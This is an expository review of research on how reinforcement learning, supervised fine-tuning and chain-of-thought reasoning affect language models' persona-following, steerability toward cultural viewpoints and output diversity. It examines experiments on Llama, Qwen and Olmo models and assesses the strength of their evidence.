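The role-play models in the population studies differed in too many ways for those studies to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Other researchers have trained a single model by several methods and compared how well each version adopts a persona or point of view. Reinforcement learning made persona-following slightly worse in some of these experiments and much better in others. The outcome depended mostly on what the training rewarded and whether the training prompts contained personas.

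### Stable accuracy and staying in character

People often begin a prompt with a role such as "You are a mathematical expert", and the role can change how many problems a model solves. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, measured this effect with 16 personas, including a physics professor, a carpenter and a kindergartener who has just learned numbers. Their persona stability score (PSS) is

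$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the worst persona}}{\text{accuracy with the best persona}}$$

A model that solves 40% of problems as a kindergartener and 80% as a mathematical expert scores 0.5, while a model that ignores the persona scores close to 1. Following the persona well can therefore lower the score, because a model that plays a kindergartener convincingly will fail at algebra.

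In one of the paper's examples, the model plays the kindergartener and has to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10, which fits the persona but gets no credit and lowers the stability score. After SFT on ordinary solutions, the same model gave a textbook derivation and the right answer, 3√13. This reply raises the stability score, even though it did not sound like a child.

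The score's formula also has two weaknesses. The score is 0 whenever any persona solves nothing, which often happens on hard problems, and it rises when the best persona gets worse.

### How rewarding right answers selects a style

Oh and colleagues explain the effect of RLVR with a simple model in which the persona changes only the style of a response, and the style affects the chance of a right answer. At the KL-penalised optimum, each right response gains a factor of exp(1/β) before rescaling. If a fraction μ(s) of the responses in style s are right, the total weight of that style changes by the factor μ(s)exp(1/β) + 1 − μ(s). Rearranged, this gives

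$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\left[1+\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)\mu(s)\right]$$

Suppose the kindergartener prompt produces a childlike style 90% of the time and a textbook style 10% of the time, and β is 0.1.

| Style | Starting share | Chance of a right answer | Factor | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childlike | 90% | 20% | 4,406 | 69% |
| Textbook | 10% | 80% | 17,621 | 31% |

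The childlike style's share falls, but it remains the more common style even though nearly every response is now right. A weaker penalty would hardly change this, because the ratio between the two factors can't exceed the ratio between the two success rates, which is 4. If the childlike style never produces a right answer, however, its factor is 1 and its share falls to about 0.05%. On this account, RLVR removes responses in which a kindergartener says that the problem is too hard, but mostly keeps those that explain a correct solution in a child's words.

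The same optimum narrows differences in accuracy between personas. If one persona solves a problem 26% of the time and another 77%, the PSS is 0.34. With β = 1, the optimum raises those figures to 49% and 90%, and the PSS to 0.54. Oh and colleagues prove that this optimum never lowers the score.

The theory is less helpful for role-play because its formula describes only prompts used in training. Ordinary RLVR trains on problems without a persona, so the formula doesn't determine what happens when a user adds one later. If training includes personas, the formula predicts less of the childlike style on mathematics problems, as in the table. However, Oh and colleagues found that such training made role-play more consistent. They note that the theory doesn't formally cover role-play, where the right response depends on the persona.

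### Results with and without personas in training

Every training run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the GSM8K training problems. PerMix-RLVR, the method the paper is named after, is ordinary RLVR with GRPO except that each prompt begins with one of 25 randomly chosen personas. None of these personas appears in the tests, and the reward still depends only on the final answer.

Oh and colleagues measured role-play with PersonaGym, a benchmark in which language models rate in-character responses from 1 to 5. Their main measure is the benchmark's persona consistency task, which tests whether a model keeps its assigned identity when questioned about it.

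| Training | Personas in prompts | Accuracy on MATH-500 | PSS on MATH-500 | Persona consistency | Average of five PersonaGym tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 | 2.76 |
| SFT | No | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| SFT, ordinary solutions | Yes | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 | 2.50 |
| SFT, solutions in the persona's voice | Yes | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 | 2.77 |
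| RLVR | No | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 | 2.79 |
| PerMix-RLVR | Yes | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 | 2.87 |

SFT reduced persona consistency by 0.66 points, about five times as much as RLVR, which reduced it by 0.13. This is probably because GSM8K's solutions are impersonal and SFT trains the model to reproduce them word for word, whereas RLVR leaves the wording free. SFT on solutions that GPT-5-mini had rewritten in the persona's voice raised consistency above the starting level, so the drop came from the examples rather than from SFT itself. The comparison between SFT and RLVR isn't perfectly even, because the SFT runs went through the problems three times and the RLVR runs once.

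The fall from 3.19 to 3.06 under RLVR is too small to be strong evidence. All the published PersonaGym task scores match averages of 32 whole-number ratings, as two judges rating 16 personas would produce. If the scores were produced that way, the fall amounts to four rating points in total. The average over all five tasks rose slightly. The clearest loss was in linguistic habits, the task about tone and vocabulary, where the score fell from 2.44 to 2.13. This is consistent with RLVR favouring a standard style, but it doesn't show a general loss of role-playing ability.

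SFT raised the PSS on MATH-500 by more than RLVR did, so the results also don't show that RLVR is unusually good at making accuracy stable. SFT did this mainly by lowering the best persona's accuracy, which fell from 46.0% to 37.2%, while the worst persona's rose only from 28.6% to 30.3%. PerMix-RLVR achieved its high score more usefully, by raising the worst persona's accuracy to 41.0%. It had no such advantage on the much harder AIME problems, where its average accuracy was 3.8%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary RLVR.

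PerMix-RLVR's gain in consistency is surprising because nothing in its reward favours staying in character. Practice at solving problems under many personas may have taught the model to do both at once. In the distance example, it plays a kindergartener who gets the simplified answer from a friend who is good at mathematics. The gain over the starting model is 0.22 points, with one training run reported per method, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

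### The comparison between Llama and Qwen

Oh and colleagues first suspected a trade-off after comparing released models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B answer MATH-500 problems as a kindergartener. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged Llama's response more childlike in 50.2% of pairs and Qwen's in 33.0%.

This comparison provides very little evidence about RLVR because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. Qwen3-32B also solves about 82% of these problems, nearly twice Llama's share, so Llama more often fails as a small child might. The comparison uses only one persona.

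The paper's evidence on stability in released models has the same problem. Four smaller Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of larger ones and had no further post-training. Three of them were about as stable on MATH-500 as Qwen3-32B. On AIME, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without RLVR had a PSS of 0.71, higher than Qwen3-32B's 0.67. Larger and more accurate models tend to be more stable in every family.

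### One-sided training on cultural values

A point of view is easier to test than a whole persona, because a question can offer one answer for each side. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used CDEval, a set of 2,953 two-choice questions about everyday decisions, covering six cultural dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Neither answer is wrong, and the choice reflects a person's comfort with uncertainty.

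For each dimension, one copy of a model was trained towards each side, then tested for default collapse and loss of steerability on questions held out from training. Default collapse means that the model nearly always takes the trained side when the prompt doesn't ask for either. Loss of steerability means that it can no longer take the other side when explicitly told to. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction in both directions. A model can have default collapse without losing steerability. For example, a vegetarian cookbook writer might want a model that nearly always gives vegetarian recipes by default but still gives a meat recipe when asked.

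The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, as well as DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. Default collapse and loss of steerability appeared with all three methods, including on questions about work and family, which were absent from the training data. SFT had extreme effects on Llama, reducing its steerability from 88% to 0.9% and raising the share of questions on which it took the trained side by default from 50% to 100%. That share starts at 50% by design because the average includes training in both directions.

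Dierking and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the usual penalty coefficient, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Their RLHF settings correspond to usual coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.001. At 0.2, Llama took the trained side by default on 52% of questions. That share rose to 69% at 0.05 and to above 90% at most weaker penalties.

In the DPO runs, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. A strong penalty therefore preserved most of the model's ability to take the other side, but not a balanced default.

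Disagreement among the people supplying the preferences did little to prevent collapse. When 75% of the preference labels favoured one side, the reward model scored that side's answer higher on nearly every question, and at β = 0.001 the default collapsed as far as it did with unanimous labels. With a 55:45 split, the model took the majority side on 70% of questions. The reward models in those runs preferred the majority side on about two-thirds of held-out questions, so the model seems to have followed its reward model's preference on each question.

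### What multiple-choice training limits

The training prompts always supplied two answers to choose from, and the model behaved differently when it had to write its own. Dierking and colleagues had a judge model rate free-text responses from 1 to 7, where 7 meant complete agreement with the requested side and 4 meant balance. After SFT, Llama almost never chose the untrained side's answer when told to, but its written responses still leaned towards that side, scoring 5.12 compared with 6.28 before training. Training therefore reduced steerability far less in ordinary writing than on multiple-choice questions.

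The RLHF runs lost more steerability in free text than SFT did. Averaged over both directions, it fell from 6.28 to between 4.3 and 5.5, compared with 5.85 after SFT. These runs differed from ordinary RLHF, so the larger drop may not mean that reinforcement learning does more damage. The model never wrote responses during training. Instead, the researchers calculated the expected reward from the probabilities of the two supplied answers. Their KL penalty applied only to changes in the balance between those answers, so nothing in the objective kept the rest of the model's text close to the starting model's.

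In free text, the runs with a stronger penalty were unexpectedly less steerable (4.31 at β = 0.1, against 5.38 at β = 0.001), and steerability fell further with longer training. At β = 0.1, the model gave only 13% of its next-token probability to the two answer letters, compared with more than 90% before training, and the judge rejected about 31% of its free-text responses as malformed. Some of the lost steerability may therefore come from general damage to the model.

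The experiments also train models in a single direction on a single dimension, whereas developers mix many goals and kinds of data. Each setting has only one run. The experiments give good evidence that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but they don't show how much steerability a commercial chat model has lost this way.

### Whether the model cannot or will not take the other side

A model that ignores an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or may identify it and still choose another. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it, specifying that they weren't asking for the model's own preference. They call success on this test recognition, and count a question only if the model answers correctly for both sides.

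| Llama 3.1, held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability in free text (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Recognition and steerability declined together, and the models failed the recognition test on most of the questions where steering failed. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed models only on recognition questions. Steerability returned after a few updates, while most of the models kept their trained default. The researchers conclude that steerability loss usually accompanies a failure to recognise the right answer, and only rarely refusal.

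The recognition test can't fully support that conclusion. It requires picking the collectivist answer when the prompt describes collectivism, so a model that has learned to pick the individualist answer whatever the prompt says will fail, even if it can still distinguish the two. The model's free-text responses suggest that it could, since they leaned towards the untrained side when prompted, and its quick recovery suggests that the training had overridden this ability without erasing it. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded alike, as the researchers acknowledge, so practice on one may directly improve the other.

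Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, and got a different result. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training again raised both, steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%. It therefore looks useful for restoring steerability, even if lost recognition didn't cause the decline.

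### Choosing the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop the default from collapsing in the first place. The developer chooses a target mix of views, q, and training adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from it. If ordinary KL-penalised training would express view v with probability p_RL(v), the new optimum expresses it with probability

$$p^*(v) \propto p_{\mathrm{RL}}(v)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}}\; q(v)^{\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}}$$

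Suppose ordinary training would produce a 99:1 split between two views and the developer wants 50:50. The result is about 91:9 when λ equals β, and about 61:39 when λ is nine times β. The method doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses that express the same view, so the model can still learn to argue each side well. DARLING rewards any difference in meaning that its classifier detects, whereas this method controls how often particular views appear.

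Stance-distribution matching, the practical version, uses a language model to rate each response on the 1-to-7 scale, then pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares them with the target. Pooling reduces the computation needed, but a model could match an evenly split target by taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, without varying its view on any question.

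In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for another. In the first run, the model took the rewarded side on 97% of questions, up from 43%, and its KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The same judge model provided the ratings for both training and evaluation. The researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

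### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Reinforcement learning can also target persona-following directly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted simulated users to stay in character through a long conversation. They note that a model playing a depressed patient may turn cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist, and suggest that RLHF contributes to this by rewarding cheerful, helpful responses.

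Researchers used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play three roles: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a mental health condition. A larger Llama model judged whether each line the simulated person spoke contradicted the persona description, and these judgments were the reward. The prompt-to-line consistency score is the share of lines that did not contradict the description.

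| Role | Consistency of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Relative gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.82 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.66 | 37.6% |

These gains would bring the scores to roughly 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. In all three roles, PPO also did better than SFT and KTO, a method that learns from a fixed set of responses labelled good or bad. The improvement lasted in conversations of up to 60 lines.

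PPO was trained to maximise the same score that the researchers used to compare the methods, which partly explains its lead over SFT and KTO. The judge agreed with human raters on about 75% of prompt-to-line judgments for the chat partner and about 90% for the other two roles, so it is a reasonable but imperfect guide. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten conversations from the trained model also supported the gains.

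A harder problem is that the judge scores one line at a time and penalises only contradictions. In one example, the judge correctly fails a line in which a woman from West Virginia repeats her partner's remark about enjoying the parks of Duluth, a city in another state. But it passes an earlier line in which she merely thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature. A model could get a perfect score by giving equally bland replies that would fit many different personas on every turn. Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that the reward may punish justified change, such as when a patient gradually responds to good advice.

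### HER's reward model and results

Du and colleagues used a broader reward for HER-32B, the role-play model that had mixed results as a simulated population. Their reward model writes criteria suited to the scene before it compares two responses. To train it, they collected principles from 300,000 simulated comparisons, which domain experts reduced to 51 principles covering 12 aspects of role-play. A strong language model then used these principles to label pairs of responses, and its labels matched expert consensus 80.5% of the time on a held-out set.

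Reward models for role-play can learn shortcuts, such as preferring the longer response or the one shown first. Du and colleagues therefore balanced the order of the responses and included pairs of different lengths. They also hid the role-play model's private plan from the reward model, which judged only the character's thoughts, actions and speech.

The researchers report that their models improved on Qwen3-32B by 30.26% on the CoSER benchmark and by 14.97% on MiniMax's role-play benchmark. In CoSER, as described in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model acts out scenes from novels, and judge models look for flaws in four areas, including fidelity to the character, and rate how severe each one is. Both gains come from SFT on rewritten dialogues as well as reinforcement learning, and the dialogues came from the same collection as the CoSER benchmark.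 Several of the researchers work at MiniMax.

Human ratings from a separate project support the overall improvement. In *MemRole* (2026), which presents a competing role-play model, people rated HER's reinforcement-learned version 6.78 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.21 for Qwen3-32B and 6.05 for CoSER-70B, a larger role-play model. These ratings again compare finished models, so they can't show how much of HER's improvement came from its last stage.

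### Reinforcement learning or the reward

The clearest contrast is between two experiments that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered persona consistency when it rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, but raised it a great deal when it rewarded lines that fit the persona. The experiments used different algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and different tests, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning inherently weakens persona-following.

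Persona-following can also improve without a persona-based reward. Ordinary RLVR and PerMix-RLVR used the same algorithm and reward and were meant to differ only in the personas in their training prompts, but their consistency scores were 3.06 and 3.41. SFT scores varied even more with the training data, from 2.53 on impersonal solutions to 3.31 on solutions written in character. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, every method reduced steerability when the training signal always favoured the same side. The content of the training explains these results better than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning does.

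A reward that a program can check can also depend on the persona. *Character-R1* (2026) designs verifiable rewards specifically for role-play and normalises them using statistics from groups of roles before the GRPO update. This may stop easy characters from dominating training.

These rewards all judge one character at a time. A model can satisfy such a reward for a thousand personas while giving most of them the same manner and opinions, as long as no line contradicts a persona's description. None of the experiments that rewarded persona-following sampled many personas repeatedly to check whether training had increased or reduced the differences between them. Researchers could check this by applying Xiao and colleagues' measures to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training with each reward.

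## What changes when thinking is switched off or redirected

Many current models can write a chain of thought before they answer, and this could affect output diversity separately from any effect of training. A model that compares several options first might settle on the same one every time. But a long chain of thought contains hundreds of randomly sampled tokens, so different samples could also reach different answers. When the model is given a persona, reasoning could help it work out what the character would think, or it could make the reply sound like an analyst describing the character.

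Karouzos and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both found that switching thinking off did little to restore variety in a model's answers. Both groups concluded that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in the thinking itself. However, other researchers got more varied answers by changing the reasoning while keeping the weights fixed.

### What each comparison changes

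"Without thinking" can refer to several different comparisons.

| Comparison | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in switch | Qwen3 with thinking on or off | Whether the model reasons first, in a model with a setting for each |
| Empty reasoning block | Olmo 3 Think, with its reasoning section closed before it writes anything | Whether the model reasons first, in a model that normally always does |
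| Separately trained models | Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct | The weights, the training data and the reasoning, all at once |
| Step-by-step prompt | An ordinary chat model told to reason before it replies | The instructions and the reasoning |

Comparing two separately trained models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also learned from different examples. The switch and the empty block are better tests because they keep the weights fixed. But a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning keeps the effects of that training even when it answers directly. Switching thinking off therefore shows how writing out the reasoning affects the output, but not how learning to reason changed the model.

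### An empty reasoning block in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's Think models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. Karouzos and colleagues switched thinking off by placing an empty pair of markers at the start of each response, so the model went straight to its answer. They tested the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same fifteen tasks as before. With and without thinking, they scored only the text after the closing marker.

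Semantic diversity stayed about the same at all three stages, but accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on IFEval, 18 on GSM8K, 20 on MBPP, 28 on algebra, and 32 on both HumanEval and geometry. A judge model rated answers to everyday instructions about as highly as before, but the win rate for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles fell by 48 points. Summaries require little calculation, so a drop that large suggests that the empty block disrupts the model in other ways too. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the empty block puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for.

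Karouzos and colleagues report that suppressing the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task at any stage, but their figures include two small exceptions. On IFEval, semantic diversity rose by 0.025, about a sixth of the gap between the base model and Think. On WritingPrompts, it rose by 0.046, from about 0.20 to 0.25. That is far below the base model's 0.54, but several times larger than the change that reinforcement learning made to Think's stories. They suggest that the reasoning imposes a narrative template.

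Logical diversity also rose on mathematics, from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. The researchers attribute this to more varied wrong answers, which fits the drop in accuracy (from 93% to about 75% on GSM8K). If the GSM8K errors were spread evenly over the problems, the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer would rise from 14% to 44%. The semantic score did not change, probably because two solutions to the same problem have similar embeddings even when they end in different numbers. An unchanged semantic score is therefore weak evidence that the answers did not become more varied.

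### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Switching thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning in writing. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models. They turned thinking off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and three sizes of Qwen3, and set it to its minimum in Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model checked any text before the final answer for a step of reasoning, such as a calculation or a comparison. Five people labelled a sample of the same texts and agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

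The table gives the share of responses that contained visible reasoning.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, with an instruction to give no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% |

With thinking off, Qwen3-32B can still show its reasoning. When asked for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide, with a diagonal of 5√5, it set up an equation for the width and solved it before giving the answer, 50. How often it shows its reasoning depends on the form of the question, even when the problem stays the same. When Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of numerical multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B showed its reasoning in 37% of the yes-or-no versions, 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended versions.

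Instructing the models to give no reasoning lowered their accuracy on open-ended mathematics by about 15 points. For four of the models, Lei and colleagues also began the response with "The answer is", so that the model had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell from 84% to 33% on open-ended problems, but only from 84% to 75% on yes-or-no questions. Some responses gave an answer, worked through the problem and then corrected the answer.

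These results make the empty-block test harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues didn't include Olmo 3, but if it behaves like the other models, its mathematics answers still contained worked solutions after the empty block. Karouzos and colleagues removed only the text between the markers, so they scored any such working as part of the answer. On mathematics, then, they probably compared a model that reasons between the markers and then writes up a solution with a model that works out the solution in its answer. This still tests whether reasoning between the markers narrows the final text, but it provides little evidence about a model that doesn't reason in writing at all.

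The problem is smaller for a personality test that asks for a single number from 1 to 5. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B showed visible reasoning in only 4% of its responses to multiple-choice questions about the humanities, compared with 60% for science and mathematics, so it probably gave most of its personality ratings directly.

### Stories with and without thinking

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, measured variety by comparing plots. They had each model write two short stories for each of 44 Reddit prompts. A judge then read one story and chose which of two others for the same prompt had the more similar narrative. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge chose that model's other story over one from another source. For this experiment the judge was a small model trained on GPT-5's decisions, which agreed with human annotators 77%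 of the time.

Qwen3-30B had a self-similarity of 89.8% with thinking on and 83.5% with it off, so thinking made its stories more alike. For OLMo 3.1, D K and Hatzel report the opposite, with lower self-similarity in the Think model (89.8%) than in the Instruct model (93.5%), although the paper appears to print these two figures in reverse order. They conclude that the effect of reasoning is mild at best and depends on the model family.

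The Qwen3 comparison switches thinking on and off in one model, while the OLMo figures come from two separately trained models, whose stories might differ for many reasons. In the two comparisons that kept the weights fixed, this one with Qwen3 and the one with the empty block in Olmo 3, stories were slightly more varied without thinking. With only 88 stories per setting, the 6-point gap in Qwen3 could be partly chance.

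The effect is small compared with the gap between models and people. In D K and Hatzel's comparison of ten models with human writers, which used a different automatic judge, most of the larger models had a self-similarity between 80% and 90%, compared with 31% for human writers.

### Personas and survey answers

Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B their personality test with thinking on and off. In the revised version of their paper, persona fidelity (ρ) was 0.94 and coverage was 0.64 in both settings. The gap between personas with high and low trait levels (Cohen's d) was 13.7 with thinking and 12.2 without, so thinking may have exaggerated the personas slightly. The complexity of the simulated population was 5.1 with thinking and 6.0 without.

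The April version described its results as identical within rounding. It gave d as 13.7 both with and without thinking, but coverage was 0.658 with thinking and 0.626 without. On one clustering measure, the run without thinking matched a third run, at default settings, to four decimal places. That is surprisingly close for separate random samples, so the revised figures are safer to use. The revised figures suggest that thinking has little effect on this test.

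This test requires little reasoning because the prompt already states the traits. Reasoning might matter more when the model has to infer an opinion from someone's circumstances. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, tested this with 5,000 real survey respondents from more than 30 countries. They gave models each person's demographic profile and checked whether the models chose the same answers. Thinking raised accuracy by 0.51 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.89 points in Qwen3-32B. Most models were right 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing.

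A model can also score higher on accuracy by varying its answers less. If 60% of people with a certain profile answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes for them is right 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the true split by answering yes at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. The small accuracy gains from thinking therefore don't show that the simulated population became more realistic.

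*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) also measured the split. It used ten models to simulate voters and survey respondents in the United States and Germany, and compared the simulated answers with those of real people in the same subgroups, such as women or residents of a particular state. The table shows how two methods changed the distance from the human answers, compared with asking each persona for a single direct answer. Negative numbers are improvements. The last row uses a different distance measure because its answers are on a scale.

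| Survey | Reasoning written before the answer | Probabilities stated for every option |
|---|---|---|
| US vote, 2016 | +0.016 | −0.073 |
| German vote, 2017 | −0.032 | −0.054 |
| German vote, 2025 | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| US social attitudes, 2021 | −0.022 | −0.028 |

Reasoning before answering brought the subgroups closer to the human surveys in three of the four cases, but it made predictions for individuals slightly worse in all three voting surveys. Reasoning may have made the answers a little more varied, which would improve a split that was too one-sided but cause more wrong predictions for individuals. Ahnert and colleagues didn't test this explanation. When they switched on the built-in thinking mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the match with subgroups didn't consistently improve and sometimes got worse. They point out that they tested only the kind of reasoning these models write by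 default.

Reasoning does clearer harm when the reply has to sound like a character. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (Feng, Dou and Kong, 2025) compared direct replies with step-by-step reasoning in 17 chat models. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four of six role-play benchmarks, including one that compares replies with Harry Potter's dialogue. It tended to raise scores on the other two, including InCharacter, which infers a character's personality from interview answers.

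Feng and colleagues then read cases in which reasoning had lowered one small model's score. They explain that the model divided its attention between reasoning and playing the character, and that the formal style of the reasoning carried over into the reply. In their example, someone tells the pirate Jack Sparrow that his ship has been stolen. GPT-4-Turbo's direct reply is "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." After reasoning, it has him decide to steal the ship back, which arguably suits him just as well. Because they read only cases where reasoning had lowered the score, they can't say how often a change of style improved a reply.

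They also found that dedicated reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, generally did poorly at role-play. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did worse than the models they started from. Those smaller models differ from their starting models in training as well as reasoning, and their decline resembles the one Oh and colleagues found after SFT on impersonal mathematics solutions. All of these models are now old. Feng and colleagues suggest teaching models to reason in a way that suits the role, and Du and colleagues later tried something similar with HER-32B's hidden plans.

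### Whether the collapse is in the weights

The weights produce the chain of thought as well as the answer. If x is the prompt, c a chain of thought and a an answer, then with thinking on the probability of the answer is

$$p(a\mid x) = \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,c)$$

With thinking on, the probability of an answer is a sum over possible chains of thought. Each term multiplies the probability that the model writes a chain by the probability of the answer given that chain. With thinking off, the model draws its answer from p(a | x, ∅), where a is the answer, x is the prompt and ∅ is the empty chain. An on/off test compares the variety of answers under these two distributions.

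Suppose a model asked to name a fruit says "apple" 90% of the time with thinking off. With thinking on, 90% of its chains settle on apple, and the answer follows the chain. The model says "apple" equally often either way, so it doesn't need a written chain to favour apples. But if a chain settled on quince, the model would answer "quince". Switching thinking on and off would rarely reveal this, because the model almost never writes such a chain.

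Unchanged diversity when the reasoning is removed therefore shows that the usual reasoning isn't needed for collapse, but a different chain of thought might still lead to more varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse can't be addressed at inference time alone, but they tested only the removal of the reasoning. A stronger test would change what the model writes in its chain of thought and check whether the answers become more varied.

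### Thinking in another language

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) gave models open-ended questions in English and started the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into another language, so that the models continued to reason in that language. After the reasoning, they inserted a sentence that switched the models back to English for the answer. The weights, the question and the language of the answer stayed the same.

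The table gives the number of different answers as a share of the fifteen drawn for each of 100 NoveltyBench questions at a temperature of 0.6. DeepSeek-14B is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Thinking in English | Average of 14 other languages | Thinking in Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
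| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 49.6% |

Out of fifteen answers, Qwen3-8B gives an average of 4.3 different ones when it thinks in English, 5.4 in the other languages and 6.2 in Hebrew. The improvement is limited, since more than half of the answers still repeat another one. It also varies by language. Thinking in Chinese barely helped Qwen3-8B (29.0%), and thinking in Malay left DeepSeek-14B slightly below its English score.

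Xu and Zhang found that thinking in languages further from English in the model's internal activations tended to produce more varied answers. They interpret this as sampling from different regions of the model's thinking. Another possibility is that models reason less steadily in languages they know less well, and this unsteadiness produces the variety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of answer quality fell by only 1 to 2 points out of 100 on average, which is evidence against a general breakdown. But the largest drop, from 95.8 to 89.2, came when DeepSeek-14B thought in Hebrew, which also made its answers much more varied than thinking in English did.

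Using a different language for each sample increased diversity further, and the advantage grew with the number of samples. Removing one language from the mix made little difference, but removing several reduced diversity substantially. Mixing languages also covered a broader range of cultural knowledge and values than raising the temperature or directly asking for diverse answers.

Changing only the chain of thought raised the number of different answers by 15 to 26% on average, which contradicts the claim that nothing done at inference can increase variety. The benefit for simulated populations is less certain, because Xu and Zhang didn't assign personas. If each persona's thinking language is chosen at random, the added variation will be unrelated to the persona. The population would look more varied, but its members would be no more distinct, as with the noisy model in the example of the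 shy and outgoing personas.

### Asking for several answers or a random seed

A prompt can also recover variety by asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues designed Verbalized Sampling to get around the typicality bias they found in preference data. The user asks for five jokes, each with an estimated probability, instead of one joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, but a typical list of five has room for less familiar ones. The researchers report that in creative writing, the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of an ordinary prompt.

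This doesn't necessarily make the model less repetitive across requests. If it gives the same list each time, three requests for five jokes produce five different jokes instead of fifteen. For many users that is still better than hearing one joke fifteen times.

Ahnert and colleagues' surveys apply the same idea by using stated probabilities. Each persona assigns probabilities to the possible answers instead of choosing one, so a minority view can appear even if it is never the persona's most likely answer. However, this means a researcher can't follow one simulated person from one question to the next.

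String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba introduced in 2025, uses the chain of thought as a source of randomness. The model first writes a random string and then uses it to make its choice. To pick an integer from 0 to 10, for example, it could turn the characters into numbers, add them up and take the remainder after division by 11. A model that usually answers 7 when asked for a random number could then spread its answers much more evenly, provided that its strings differ and it does the arithmetic correctly. The model would hardly ever write such a chain of thought unprompted, so a test that only switches thinking on or off can't rule out this effect.

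Simpler methods increased the diversity of stories less. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human stories. The judge only decides which of two stories is closer, so this measure can miss all the models' stories moving further apart if the human ones remain the most distant.

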